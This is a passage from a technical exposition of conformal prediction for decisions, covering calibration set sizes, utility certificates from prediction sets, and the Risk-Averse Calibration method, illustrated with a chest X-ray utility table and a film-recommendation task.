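A hospital that buys a finished network can use all its labelled cases for calibration. If it trains the network itself, it must split them between training and calibration. More training data helps the predictor tell patients apart, which can raise the floor for any n, while more calibration data reduces the margin.

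Many studies divide the data in half. Das, Yaghooti and colleagues (2026), in *On Optimal Data Splitting for Split Conformal Prediction*, work out when that is a good choice by finding which division makes prediction intervals for a numerical outcome shortest on average under the marginal guarantee. Intervals are longer than ideal partly because of the predictor's error, which shrinks as some power of the number of training cases n₁. Noise in the calibration quantile adds a further term of order 1/n₂, where n₂ is the number of calibration cases. The best division balances these two sources of extra length.

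For linear regression with symmetric noise, the squared error of the predictor also shrinks as 1/n₁, so n₁ and n₂ should grow in proportion. In simulations with five input variables and between 100 and 2,000 cases, splitting the cases nearly in half gave the shortest intervals. The error of kernel regression, which predicts by averaging the outcomes of similar cases, shrinks more slowly, so with d input variables n₁ should grow as n₂ to the power 1 + d/4. With five variables, ten times as many calibration cases would require almost 180 times as many training cases. For neural networks, only upper bounds on the error exist, so the theory is a rougher guide.

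These results give growth rates but not constants. Das and colleagues therefore suggest finding the best training share on small subsamples and extrapolating. The user tries several training shares on each subsample, for example from 40% to 90%, and notes which gives the shortest interval. The user then averages these best shares and uses the growth rate to calculate the share for the full dataset. If 70% is best with 500 cases in the five-variable kernel example, the formula gives about 91% with 5,000.

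For a high-confidence floor on utility, the calibration set should probably be larger than this. The safety margin shrinks only as 1/√n₂, much more slowly than the 1/n₂ term in the average interval length. If training error affected the floor as it affects the intervals, then balancing it against the safety margin in the linear case would require n₁ to grow only as √n₂. Das and colleagues get the same rate when they account for the variability of interval length as well as its average.

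### The 1,000-case rule and small datasets

Angelopoulos and Bates suggest that about 1,000 calibration cases are enough for most purposes, based on the range of 88% to 92% success mentioned earlier for α = 0.1. Corbetta, Finos and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints*, repeat the advice and calculate that about 96% of the Beta distribution lies in that range. They recommend using the smallest calibration set that brings the success rate close enough to the target, since the remaining cases can train the classifier and a larger calibration set takes more computing time.

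The acceptable gap between the true failure rate and the target α depends on the size of α. In Hulsman's tables, a marginal 10% certificate based on 1,000 cases has a true failure rate of at most 11.6% with 95% confidence, which is 16% above the target. For a 1% certificate, the limit is 1.57%, or 57% above the target. A hospital that wants the same relative precision at 1% as at 10% needs about eleven times as many cases.

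Marques F. instead tabulates sample sizes for an absolute tolerance. Keeping the success rate within one percentage point of 95%, with 95% probability, requires 1,806 cases. Keeping it within half a point requires 7,278, about four times as many, as expected from the square-root law. For a target success rate of 90%, the one-point tolerance requires 3,448 cases.

Some users will never have 1,000 cases. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) deals with surrogate models, which are fast approximations of costly engineering simulations or experiments. Even a large dataset may hold few cases for one region of an aircraft. It finds that with 100 calibration cases and a 90% target, close to half of standard conformal predictors have a true success rate below the target, and about one in ten are below 86%.

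Their remedy is to have the user set a minimum success rate and a confidence level, and then to choose the rank from the Beta distribution. This gives the high-confidence guarantee above, which *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* had already proved for conformal prediction in 2012. The practical contribution is an accessible explanation and open Python code that works alongside common conformal prediction libraries.

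The method cannot make up for the information a small sample lacks. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues acknowledge that it gives wider intervals, and they suggest lowering the minimum success rate or the confidence if the intervals are too wide to be useful. For a hospital with 100 cases and α = δ = 0.05, k is 2. Raising δ to 0.1 leaves k at 2. Raising α to 0.1 while keeping δ at 0.05 increases k to 5, the rank that the marginal rule uses at α = 0.05. The hospital would then announce the same floor as under the marginal rule, but would describe it as failing for at most 10% of patients with 95% confidence, instead of 5% on average.

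### Checking a certificate on test data

A hospital can check its certificate on m further patients not used in training or calibration. *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (2026) points out that this check has two sources of randomness. The calibration set determines the true failure rate, and the test set gives a noisy measurement of it.

The number of test failures therefore follows a beta-binomial distribution, which is a binomial whose failure probability is itself drawn from the Beta law. The standard deviation of the observed failure rate is approximately

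√(α(1 − α)(1/n + 1/m)).

With 500 calibration cases and α = 0.05, the standard deviation of the observed error rate is 2.4 percentage points for 100 test patients, 1.4 for 500 and 1.0 for 5,000. Testing more than 5,000 patients hardly reduces it, because the remaining variation comes from the calibration set.

Leaving out the 1/n term leads to false alarms. Suppose 6.5% of 5,000 test patients fall below a marginal 5% floor. The ordinary binomial formula gives a standard deviation of 0.31 points, which makes the result look almost five standard deviations too high. The correct standard deviation is 1.02 points, so the result is only about one and a half standard deviations too high. That is no reason to suspect an error in the code or the data.

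In the same result, this certificate failed for more than 5% of the test patients. The hospital should use one calculation to check whether the method is working properly and another to estimate how often this floor fails. For the failure rate, Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues recommend a Clopper–Pearson interval computed from the test cases alone. With 35 failures among 500 test patients, the 95% interval runs from 4.9% to 9.6%, so the true rate could still be 5%.

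A high-confidence certificate should meet a stricter standard. With 500 calibration cases and k = 17, the expected failure rate is 3.4%. If the whole interval lies above 5%, either the hospital drew one of the unlucky calibration sets that δ allows for, or an assumption is wrong.

When a single check is inconclusive, repeating it with new calibration and test sets helps. Angelopoulos and Bates show that averaging over R independent repetitions reduces the standard deviation by a factor of √R. In an experiment on cell types, Corbetta and colleagues deliberately gave the calibration and test sets different mixtures of cells, and standard conformal prediction reached 87.8% success against a target of 90%. To rule out an unlucky split, they repeated the experiment with 100 splits that kept the same two mixtures. The average was 86.4%, with a standard error of 0.13 points, which is too far below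 the target to be due to chance.

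## Choosing actions from prediction sets

A hospital without a policy can use a single set of held-out cases to get both a policy and its certificate. Conformal prediction turns the network's output for each patient into a set of conditions that the patient might have. The hospital then takes the action with the highest worst-case utility over those conditions and reports that utility as the floor.

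### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction needs a score s(x, y), a number that is high when outcome y fits the predictor's output for x badly. A common choice is s(x, y) = 1 − f_x(y), one minus the predicted probability of y. The method works as follows:

1. For each calibration case, compute the score of the true outcome, S_i = s(X_i, Y_i).
2. Compute k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋ and take the k-th highest score as the threshold q.
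3. For a new case x, let C(x) contain every outcome whose score is at most q. With the score above, these are the outcomes with f_x(y) ≥ 1 − q.

If k is 0, C(x) must contain every outcome. Textbooks usually define q as the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th lowest score, which is the same number.

When the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, the sets satisfy the coverage guarantee

P[Y ∈ C(X)] ≥ 1 − α.

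The proof is the earlier rank argument, with scores in place of utilities. The true outcome falls outside the set only if its score exceeds q, which happens with probability at most k/(n + 1). This guarantee is marginal. If the cases are independent, the hospital can get a high-confidence version by using the lower ranks given earlier.

Suppose n = 99, α = 0.1 and the tenth-highest score, q, is 0.93. The set for a new patient then contains every condition with a predicted probability of at least 7%. The patient from the first section, with probabilities of 0.80 for normal, 0.05 for pneumonia, 0.10 for COVID-19 and 0.05 for lung opacity, gets the set {Normal, COVID-19}. A patient with a 95% probability of a normal X-ray gets {Normal}. With a worse network, true conditions would more often have low predicted probabilities, so q would be higher and the sets larger, but coverage would still be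 at least 90%.

A very accurate network can cause the opposite problem. If q is 0.4, a patient whose most likely condition has a probability of 55% gets an empty set, which gives the hospital nothing to act on. Adding the most likely condition to every empty set solves this without reducing coverage.

### From coverage to a certificate

The max-min rule and its floor are

a(x) = the action a that maximises min u(a, y) over y in C(x),

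ν(x) = min u(a(x), y) over y in C(x).

The proof that ν is a valid certificate takes three lines:

1. If Y is in C(X), then u(a(X), Y) is at least the lowest utility of a(X) over C(X), which is ν(X).
2. So whenever the set contains the true outcome, the patient reaches the floor.
3. Therefore P[u(a(X), Y) ≥ ν(X)] ≥ P[Y ∈ C(X)] ≥ 1 − α.

For {Normal}, the best action is no action, with a floor of 10. For {Normal, COVID-19}, no action could earn 0, antibiotics and quarantine could each earn 2, and additional testing earns at least 4, so the hospital tests the patient and announces a floor of 4. The utility table determines the answer for every possible set:

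| Prediction set | Action | Floor |
|---|---|---|
| {Normal} | No action | 10 |
| {Pneumonia} | Antibiotics | 10 |
| {COVID-19} | Quarantine | 10 |
| {Lung opacity} | Additional testing | 10 |
| {COVID-19, Lung opacity} | Additional testing | 8 |
| Any other set of two or more illnesses | Additional testing | 7 |
| Normal and at least one illness | Additional testing | 4 |

The certificate is valid even though the policy now depends on the calibration cases, because the hospital uses those cases only to compute the threshold q, and the coverage guarantee already accounts for this.

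The second inequality in the proof can be very loose, to the hospital's disadvantage. Coverage counts a patient as a failure whenever the true condition lies outside the set, even if the patient's utility still reaches the floor. For example, a patient with the set {Normal, COVID-19} who has pneumonia gets a utility of 7 from testing, well above the promised 4. Testing always gives a utility of at least 4, so every condition left out of such a set uses up part of the allowed 10% without raising the floor.

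The argument works for any action, including one that a doctor picks against the rule. A doctor who sees {Normal, COVID-19} and sends the patient home still has a certificate, but its floor is 0. *Certified Decisions* (Andrews and Chen, 2025) proves the corresponding result for confidence sets, which are sets of plausible values for an unknown parameter. It shows that any decision's worst loss over the set is a valid bound on its loss, and that the minimax decision has the lowest such bound.

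### When the set is all the hospital has

Kiyani and colleagues prove that the max-min rule is optimal for a decision maker who knows only the sets and their coverage. In their game, the decision maker chooses a rule that maps sets to actions, and an adversary then picks any distribution of patients and conditions for which coverage is at least 1 − α. The rule's score is the highest average certificate it supports under that distribution. For α below 0.5, no rule has a higher worst-case score than max-min.

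The adversary does best by making every patient identical, with the prediction set least favourable to the decision maker and the condition in that set for which the chosen action does worst. Coverage is then 100%, so this distribution is allowed. No rule can therefore guarantee more than the max-min floor for that set, and the max-min rule guarantees at least this much under every allowed distribution. The proof works for any α below 1, so the restriction to α below 0.5 seems unnecessary.

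This notion of optimality is rather weak, because it depends only on the least favourable set. If a patient can get the set {Normal, COVID-19}, the worst-case score of max-min is 4, and a hospital that tests everybody and ignores the sets also scores 4. A better reason to use max-min is that it gives each patient the action with the highest minimum score over the labels in that patient's set.

Max-min also gives no weight to outcomes outside the prediction set. That suits a decision maker who maximises value at risk, but Wang and Dobriban (2026) argue in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* that anyone who minimises expected loss must also consider those outcomes.

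### Why sets lose nothing in principle

A set of conditions contains much less information than four probabilities, so one might expect a hospital that acts only on sets to end up with lower floors. The main theorem of Kiyani and colleagues is that it need not. They compare two optimisation problems:

- **Over policies and certificates:** maximise E[ν(X)] subject to P[u(a(X), Y) ≥ ν(X)] ≥ 1 − α.
- **Over prediction sets:** maximise the average max-min floor, E[max over a of min over y in C(X) of u(a, y)], subject to P[Y ∈ C(X)] ≥ 1 − α.

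The two problems have the same optimal value, and a solution to either can be converted into a solution to the other. Going from sets to policies uses the three-line proof above. To go the other way, take any policy a(x) with a valid certificate ν(x) and define

C(x) = {y : u(a(x), y) ≥ ν(x)}.

C(x) contains the outcomes for which a(x) gives a utility of at least ν(x). The true outcome lies in C(X) exactly when the patient's utility reaches this floor, so coverage equals the certificate's success rate, which is at least 1 − α. The max-min action has a floor of at least ν(x) over the set, because a(x) already does. If ν(x) is higher than any utility a(x) can give, the set is empty. Kiyani and colleagues then add the outcome that allows the highest utility in the table, which is why they need the cap on ν(x).

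Here are some conversions for the X-ray table:

| Original action and floor | Set of conditions that meet the floor | Max-min action and floor |
|---|---|---|
| No action, 10 | {Normal} | No action, 10 |
| Additional testing, 7 | {Pneumonia, COVID-19, Lung opacity} | Additional testing, 7 |
| Antibiotics, 3 | {Pneumonia, COVID-19, Lung opacity} | Additional testing, 7 |
| Quarantine, 4 | {COVID-19, Lung opacity} | Additional testing, 8 |

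The conversion returns the original decision in the first two rows. In the last two, it finds a better action that fails for exactly the same patients.

The table also makes the theorem less surprising. Each patient's set encodes an action and a floor, and whoever designs the sets can choose them using all the probabilities, even though the sets themselves don't contain all of that information.

Andrews and Chen independently found a similar theorem, also by turning a bound on loss into a set. Their theorem concerns unknown parameters rather than the outcomes of new cases, and it gives a bound that is at least as tight on every dataset, up to an arbitrarily small error, rather than only on average. They acknowledge that it does not distinguish good sets from bad ones, but it does rule out some common procedures, such as recommending the treatment with the highest estimated benefit. Suppose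 one treatment's estimated benefit is 8, give or take 3, and another's is 7, give or take 1, with margins that hold jointly with 95% confidence. The first treatment has the higher estimate, but its lower bound is 5, while the second's is 6. Andrews and Chen found real cases of this kind when choosing which language model should answer a query.

### What the equivalence leaves open

The theorem is about the average certificate, so it has that objective's weaknesses. Prediction sets that are empty for a random tenth of patients and contain every condition for the rest have 90% coverage. Filling the empty sets as in the proof gives that tenth of patients a floor of 10 that nothing in their X-rays supports. This is the file-number trick from the first section, applied to sets.

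The theorem also assumes that the sets are the best possible ones for the utility table, which requires knowing the true probabilities. Sets from a generic score such as 1 − f_x(y) are valid, but they can be far too cautious. Suppose there are two equally large groups of patients, the network's probabilities are exactly right, and the calibration set is very large:

| Group | Normal | COVID-19 | Lung opacity |
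|---|---|---|---|
| A | 86% | 14% | 0% |
| B | 50% | 38% | 12% |

With α = 0.1, the threshold keeps all conditions with a probability of at least 14%. Raising it further would remove COVID-19 from group A's set and reduce coverage from 94% to 87%. Both groups therefore get {Normal, COVID-19}, and the hospital tests everyone and announces a floor of 4, which it could have done without a network or any data.

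The hospital could instead use {Normal} for group A and all the conditions for group B. Coverage is then 93%, and group A goes home with a floor of 10. The average floor rises from 4 to 7, and average utility rises from 5.4 to 7.4. The generic sets did worse because they used six percentage points of the allowance to leave out lung opacity in group B, which did not raise the floor. The score reflects how likely a condition is, but not how much leaving it out would help.

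*Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (2026) reports this problem when applying a worst-case rule to automated tutoring, where it is unclear which teaching strategy is right. The prediction sets were often large, and more than half included the two strategies with the lowest utility, giving the solution and giving a generic answer. The rule then selected the reply that scored best under these strategies. Allowing more errors would have made the sets smaller but less reliable.

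The choice of sets can matter more than the choice of action rule. On the X-ray data with the original utilities, Wang and Dobriban applied both max-min and their own rule, which accounts for outcomes outside the set, to three kinds of generic conformal sets. The two rules performed almost identically on each kind.

### Calibrated probabilities as the alternative

Some researchers doubt that decision makers should be given prediction sets at all. In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that the value of conformal sets to people is still unclear, because it isn't known how coverage relates to their goals and strategies. Calibrated probabilities come with a clear decision rule, best response, which means choosing the action with the highest expected utility under those probabilities. But they are hard to get. According to *Robust Decision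 Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, the data needed to calibrate a predictor fully without making it less accurate grows exponentially with the number of outcomes.

That paper asks what to do with forecasts that are only partly calibrated. Write Y as a list of zeros with a 1 for the true condition, so that Y − f(X) is the forecast error. A forecast passes a test h, which is a function of the forecast, if

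E[h(f(X)) · (Y − f(X))] = 0.

Full calibration means passing every such test. If a forecast passes only some of them, several true outcome frequencies remain possible for each forecast value. The robust rule picks the action with the highest worst-case expected utility over these possibilities. When the forecast passes all the tests, this is the same as best responding to it. With no tests, the rule ignores the forecast and picks the action with the highest worst-case utility over all outcomes, which for the X-ray table means testing everyone.

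Binning is an intermediate case. Many practitioners group forecasts into bins and correct the average error in each bin. The robust rule then responds to the average forecast in the bin, so it can be less cautious than best response for an individual patient. Suppose a bin contains patients with a predicted probability of a normal X-ray between 50% and 70%, with an average of 60%, and the illnesses keep their relative odds. Since 60% is above the 57% threshold, the robust rule sends everyone in the bin home, including patients at 52% whom best response would have tested.

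The rule becomes best response as soon as the forecast is decision calibrated. This takes one test per action, or four for the X-ray table, and further tests don't change the rule. A decision-calibrated forecast is right on average among the patients for whom a given action is the best response, so the average utility of best response is the same in every remaining possibility. One of these possibilities is that the forecast is fully calibrated, in which case no other rule does better, so no rule can have a better worst case.

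The paper tests the robust rule on two regression problems, choosing staffing levels for a bike-sharing scheme and investment levels for Californian housing. Training a network to minimise squared error makes it approximately pass the test h(v) = v without extra work, and the robust rule relies on this test alone. The table gives average utility on ordinary test data and under the distribution that is worst for each rule:

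| Problem | Rule | Ordinary data | Own worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bike sharing | Best response | 0.474 | 0.393 |
| Bike sharing | Robust | 0.463 | 0.410 |
| Housing | Best response | 0.216 | 0.155 |
| Housing | Robust | 0.207 | 0.164 |

Robustness costs 2% to 4% of average utility on ordinary data and gains 4% to 6% in the worst case.

These results are consistent with the equivalence theorem because they concern a different aim. Simeone explains that a decision maker needs probabilities to maximise average utility but can maximise value at risk with only a prediction set. In the X-ray experiment, the baseline that sent home over 60% of COVID-19 patients chose the best response to a decision-calibrated model, so decision calibration does not prevent frequent serious mistakes.

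Calibrated probabilities can still support a certificate. If a forecast is decision calibrated and the patients sent home have an average predicted probability of 94% for a normal X-ray, then exactly 94% of them are healthy, and a floor of 10 fails for the other 6%. This result assumes that the forecast is perfectly decision calibrated over the whole population, which a finite sample can establish only approximately. Conformal coverage, by contrast, holds at any sample size and for any predictor.

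Probability forecasts and prediction sets can each serve users with different utility tables. A forecast can be decision calibrated for many tables if it passes the tests for all of them. A prediction set with 90% coverage gives a valid floor on utility for every table, although a set that suits one hospital may give another a very low floor. Andrews and Chen point out that confidence sets also give a valid floor for every table.

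A hospital with enough data can also calibrate the network's probabilities on one part of the data and use the rank rule on the rest to certify best response.

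## Fitting the prediction sets to the utility function

The score 1 − f_x(y) depends only on how likely a condition is, so the resulting sets can use up the allowed failure rate by leaving out conditions without raising any floor. Risk-Averse Calibration (RAC), the algorithm of Kiyani and colleagues, builds the sets from both the probabilities and the utility table. The safety condition limits only the average failure rate, so a hospital can accept more risk for some patients and less for others. RAC accepts more risk where doing so raises the floor most.

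### What coverage costs for one patient

Assume for now that the network's probabilities are correct, and suppose the hospital wants to promise one patient a minimum utility with probability at least t. For each action, the hospital finds the highest utility that the action reaches with at least that probability. The highest of these values is θ(x, t), and a(x, t) is the action that attains it.

Two patients will serve as examples. Their probabilities, in the order of the utility table (normal, pneumonia, COVID-19, lung opacity), are:

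- Patient 1: (0.90, 0.04, 0.05, 0.01)
- Patient 2: (0.50, 0.05, 0.40, 0.05)

For Patient 1, taking no action yields 10 with probability 0.90, so θ is 10 for every t up to 0.90. For larger t, taking no action guarantees at most 1, while additional testing yields at least 4 whatever the condition, so θ drops to 4. For Patient 2, θ drops from 10 to 4 at t = 0.50.

The matching prediction set contains the conditions for which the chosen action keeps the promise:

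C(x, t) = {y : u(a(x, t), y) ≥ θ(x, t)}.

For Patient 1, C(x, t) is {Normal} up to t = 0.90 and all four conditions for larger t. Kiyani and colleagues prove that no other set with coverage of at least t for this patient has a higher max-min floor. If a set contains the true condition with probability at least t, then every action yields at least its worst utility over the set with probability at least t. That worst utility therefore cannot exceed θ(x, t), and C(x, t) attains this bound.

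With the X-ray table, every patient has at most four options worth considering:

| Floor | Action | Prediction set | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Best action for the likeliest condition | The likeliest condition | Its probability |
| 8 | Additional testing | {COVID-19, Lung opacity} | Sum of the two probabilities |
| 7 | Additional testing | All three illnesses | 1 − probability of normal |
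| 4 | Additional testing | All four conditions | 1 |

### One price for all patients

The hospital now has to choose a coverage t(x) for each patient. It wants the highest average floor, E[θ(X, t(X))], subject to an average coverage E[t(X)] of at least 1 − α. RAC reduces this to the choice of a single number β, the price of coverage in units of utility. At price β, each patient gets the coverage

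g(x, β) = argmax over s of θ(x, s) + βs, for s between 0 and 1.

When β is 0, only the floor counts. As β rises, more patients move to a lower floor that is more certain to hold. For Patient 1, the choice is between 10 + 0.90β for no action and 4 + β for testing, which are equal at β = 60. For Patient 2, it is between 10 + 0.50β and 4 + β, which are equal at β = 12. If the hospital sees equal numbers of each, the results are:

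| Price β | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Average coverage | Average floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 12 | No action, 10 | No action, 10 | 70% | 10 |
| Between 12 and 60 | No action, 10 | Testing, 4 | 95% | 7 |
| Above 60 | Testing, 4 | Testing, 4 | 100% | 4 |

At α = 0.05, any price between 12 and 60 is therefore right. The generic score does worse on the same patients. To reach 95% coverage, its sets must include every condition with a probability of at least 5%, which gives {Normal, COVID-19} for Patient 1 and all four conditions for Patient 2. The hospital therefore tests both patients and guarantees a utility of 4. RAC also finds the better sets for groups A and B of the previous section, where the sets switch at prices of about 43 and 12.

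A single value of β is enough for all patients. Suppose that the average of g(X, β) is exactly 1 − α for some β. For each patient x, the coverage g(x, β) maximizes the floor plus β times the coverage. Any other assignment with a higher average floor must therefore have a lower average coverage, which violates the constraint that average coverage be at least 1 − α.

Proving that such a β exists is harder, because θ falls in steps and the problem is not convex. Kiyani and colleagues relax it to an infinite-dimensional linear program and show that the relaxation changes nothing, provided that X has a continuous distribution and almost every patient has a single best coverage at each positive β. These conditions fail when there are only two kinds of patient. Average coverage jumps from 70% to 95% at β = 12, so no β gives exactly 90%. The best policy at α = 0.1 would send home a random fifth of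 the patients like Patient 2, for an average floor of 7.6. Kiyani and colleagues break such ties by adding a little noise to the probabilities, which has the same effect.

For patients who are more likely healthy than not, β sets a probability threshold for sending them home. Only the floors of 10 and 4 matter for these patients, and the decision for a patient whose probability of being normal is p switches at β = 6/(1 − p). The hospital therefore sends home those with p above 1 − 6/β and tests the rest. The threshold is 90% when β = 60, and when β = 14 it is roughly the 57% that maximises expected utility. RAC in effect uses the calibration data to set the threshold.

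### Finding the price on the calibration data

In practice, the hospital doesn't know the true probabilities, so it puts the network's probabilities f_x(y) into all the formulas above. This gives a set Ĉ(x; β) for every patient and every price. To choose the price for a new patient x, it does the following:

1. Pick one of the possible conditions, y, and assume that the new patient has it.
2. Find the lowest price β_y at which the sets contain the right condition for at least a share 1 − α of the n + 1 cases, made up of the n calibration cases and the new patient.
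3. Keep y if Ĉ(x; β_y) contains it.
4. Repeat for every other condition. The conditions kept form the final prediction set.
5. Apply the max-min rule to the final set, and announce its floor.

Suppose there are 99 calibration cases and α is 0.05. The network gives 50 of the cases the same probabilities as Patient 1, and 46 of these turn out to be healthy. It gives the other 49 the same probabilities as Patient 2, and 25 of these turn out to be healthy.

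| Price β | Set for cases like Patient 1 | Set for cases like Patient 2 | Calibration cases covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 12 | {Normal} | {Normal} | 71 |
| From 12 to just below 60 | {Normal} | All four | 95 |
| 60 or more | All four | All four | 99 |

The sets must cover 95 of the 100 cases. Suppose the new patient is like Patient 1. If the hospital assumes that the patient is healthy, a price of 12 covers 96 cases, and {Normal} contains the assumed condition, so the hospital keeps "normal". If it assumes COVID-19, a price of 12 still covers the required 95, but {Normal} does not contain COVID-19, so the hospital drops COVID-19. It drops the other two illnesses for the same reason. The final set is {Normal}, and the hospital sends the patient home with a floor of 10.

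Now suppose that five of the 50 were ill instead of four. A price of 12 then covers only 94 calibration cases. Assuming that the new patient is healthy brings the total to 95, but assuming that the patient is ill leaves it at 94, so the search moves up to a price of 60. The set then contains all four conditions, and the hospital tests the patient and promises 4. The method counts the new patient as a possible sixth failure, one more than the five allowed, just as the rank rule counts an imaginary patient who does worse than everybody else.

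Even with perfectly accurate probabilities, only about 43% of calibration sets with this split of cases would have four or fewer ill patients among the 50. The best policy here uses the entire 5% allowance, so sampling variation often rules it out. At α = 0.1, the corresponding figure is 98%.

The search for each condition is necessary because RAC's sets do not always grow as the weight on coverage rises. With a generic score, raising the threshold only adds conditions, so each calibration case has one cut-off and the rank rule can sort the cut-offs. For a patient with probabilities (0.32, 0.08, 0.30, 0.30), RAC's set is {Normal} below a weight of about 7, {COVID-19, Lung opacity} between 7 and 10, and all four conditions above 10. If this patient is healthy, the set includes the correct label at a weight of 5, omits it at 8 and includes it again at 12. Kiyani and colleagues point out that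 methods based on a threshold for a fixed score therefore cannot always produce the best sets.

The searches resemble full conformal prediction but require much less computation, since the hospital only looks for one number each time and never retrains the network.

### Why a bad predictor costs utility but not validity

The coverage guarantee is P[Y ∈ C(X)] ≥ 1 − α for the final set, and the proof never mentions the network's accuracy:

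1. The final set contains the true condition exactly when the search that assumes the true condition keeps it.
2. That search uses n + 1 cases with their true conditions and treats them all alike, so reordering them does not change the price it finds.
3. At that price, the sets cover at least a share 1 − α of the n + 1 cases. Under exchangeability, the new patient is equally likely to be any of them, so the chance that the set covers the new patient is at least 1 − α.

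The max-min rule then turns coverage into a utility certificate, as in the previous section. The guarantee is marginal, and it requires the hospital to fix the network, the utility table and α without looking at the calibration cases. The network must also give every condition positive probability. Otherwise, even a very high price might not bring every condition into the set, and the hospital would need to fall back on the full set.

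A poor network makes the sets less useful. *COVID‑19 detection from chest X-ray images using transfer learning* uses the same public database and lists 10,192 normal X-rays, 3,616 with COVID-19, 1,345 with viral pneumonia and 6,012 with lung opacity. Suppose a network ignores the image and always outputs each class's share of the database, giving every patient a 48% probability of being normal. All patients then switch from no action to testing at the same price, about 11.6. At α = 0.05 the price must reach that level, so the hospital tests everyone and promises 4, which it could have done without a network.

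The hospital also ends up testing everyone if the network is confident and wrong. If the network gives every patient a 99% probability of being normal, the switch happens at a price of 600, and because half of the calibration patients are ill, the search raises the price to that level.

Some errors in the network's probabilities do no harm. Suppose it overstates the probability of a normal X-ray, giving 99% for Patient 1 and 80% for Patient 2. The sets then switch at prices of 600 and 30, but any price between those two produces the same two sets as before. For patients like these, only the network's ranking matters, because the calibration data correct the scale.

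There is no comparable guarantee for utility. Kiyani and colleagues argue that RAC's decisions approach the best possible ones as the network's probabilities approach the true ones, but they do not bound the loss of utility for a given network and sample size. Wang and Dobriban, whose algorithm for expected loss has the same structure, say such a guarantee is hard to establish in general.

### Shifting failures from one patient to another

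At α = 0.05, the promise to Patient 1 fails 10% of the time and the promise to Patient 2 never fails. The average failure rate is 5%, as required, and the arrangement seems reasonable. It seems less reasonable at α = 0.30, where the optimal price is below 12, so the hospital sends both patients home and promises each a utility of 10. Patient 2 has a 45% chance of pneumonia or COVID-19, which would give a utility of 0, and a 5% chance of lung opacity, which would give a utility of 1. The promise to Patient 2 therefore fails half the time, but the certificate is still valid because average coverage is 70%.

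A hospital that applied α = 0.30 to Patient 2 alone would not decide this way. Taking no action yields 10 with probability 0.50 and at least 1 with probability 0.55. Both probabilities are below the required 0.70, so the value at risk is 0, compared with at least 4 for testing. The averaged problem allows the decision because Patient 1 uses only 10 of the 30 percentage points and Patient 2 can use the rest.

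The patients are also worse off on average. Under the policy for α = 0.05, expected utility is 9.01 for Patient 1 and 6.05 for Patient 2, an average of 7.5. Sending Patient 2 home lowers that patient's expected utility to 5.05 and the average to 7.0. But the average certificate rises from 7 to 10, so a hospital that compared policies only by their certificates would choose the worse one.

A small α limits the problem. If a group's promises fail half the time, the group is at most a fraction 2α of all patients, or one in ten at α = 0.05. A separate guarantee for each action (described in a later section) would not help in this example, because both kinds of patient get the same action and its promise fails for exactly 30% of them.

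### The experiments

Kiyani and colleagues tested RAC on two tasks. On the chest X-rays, they used Google's Inception-v3 network and tested on the 20% of images left after training and calibration. With the full database, that makes about 2,100 calibration cases and 4,200 test cases. They compared RAC with four baselines:

- Best response to a decision-calibrated version of the network.
- The max-min rule on conformal sets with the score 1 − f_x(y).
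- The max-min rule with a score that adds up the probabilities of all conditions likelier than y.
- The max-min rule with a score that Cortes-Gomez and colleagues designed specifically for this rule in 2024.

All the set-based methods reached their target coverage. RAC had the highest average certificate at every α, and its average utility was higher than the other set-based methods'. At α = 0.02, RAC chose no action in under 10% of COVID-19 cases, compared with over 60% for best response, and its average utility was less than 5% below best response's.

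The second task used MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. For each user-film pair, the policy decides whether to recommend the film. The utility of recommending a film is the user's rating minus 3, which ranges from −2 to 2, and the utility of not recommending it is 0. Kiyani and colleagues trained a neural network on 80% of the pairs and used 10% each for calibration and testing. Compared with best response, RAC at α = 0.05 made 75% fewer critical errors, defined as recommending a film that the user rated 1 or 2, but its average utility was 15% lower.

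In the film task, every failure comes from a recommendation, because not recommending always yields a utility of 0 and so can't fall below a floor of 0. If the policy recommended one film in five, then at α = 0.05 a quarter of its recommendations could fall below their floor without violating the guarantee.

Reducing critical errors is easy if utility doesn't matter. A hospital that tested everybody would never leave a COVID-19 patient untreated, and its average utility would be 6.6 with the database's mix of conditions. The X-ray result is impressive only because RAC avoided most of these errors with only slightly lower average utility than best response.

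Zhu and colleagues repeated both experiments with 40 random seeds, and their figures suggest that the X-ray network was rather weak. At α = 0.05, RAC's sets contained 3.25 of the four conditions on average, about the same as if three quarters of patients had the full set and the rest had a single condition. RAC never chose quarantine, although it is the best action for COVID-19. Best response never chose it either. Under this table, best response picks quarantine whenever the probability of COVID-19 is above 75%, so the calibrated network never gave a test image that high a probability. Much of RAC's advantage in critical errors probably came from ordering tests for patients about whom the network was unsure. A better network would leave less room for such gains over best response, but it would let RAC guarantee much more than 4.

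Wang and Dobriban also repeated the X-ray experiment, using 20 random splits of the data. Best response again had the best average result but made far more critical errors than RAC. Their method, which accounts for conditions outside the prediction set, made fewer critical errors than RAC but had a slightly worse average result.

The published version of Kiyani and colleagues' paper adds the full distribution of utilities. As α falls, RAC produces fewer very low utilities but also fewer of the highest ones, because it sends fewer healthy patients home. Kiyani and colleagues suggest that practitioners use plots of this trade-off to choose α. This is sensible, but the hospital must fix α before the final calibration, so the plots should come from cases not used in that calibration.

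### When the utility table is wrong

A prediction set gives a valid floor for every utility table, so a hospital that changes its table can apply the max-min rule to the same sets and report the new floors at the same α without new data. It can even choose the new table after seeing a patient's set. However, the new floors may be low because RAC fitted the sets to the old table. To refit the sets, the hospital has to run the search again with a new table that does not depend on the calibration cases.

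The X-ray table seems to need a correction. It gives antibiotics a utility of 10 for pneumonia, and ChatGPT's justification for this entry refers to bacterial pneumonia. But the pneumonia images in the database show viral pneumonia, which antibiotics do not treat. For COVID-19, also a viral disease, the table gives antibiotics a 3. If 3 is also the right value for viral pneumonia, a patient with the set {Pneumonia} should get additional testing and a floor of 7, instead of antibiotics and a floor of 10. The action and floor for every other set would stay the same.

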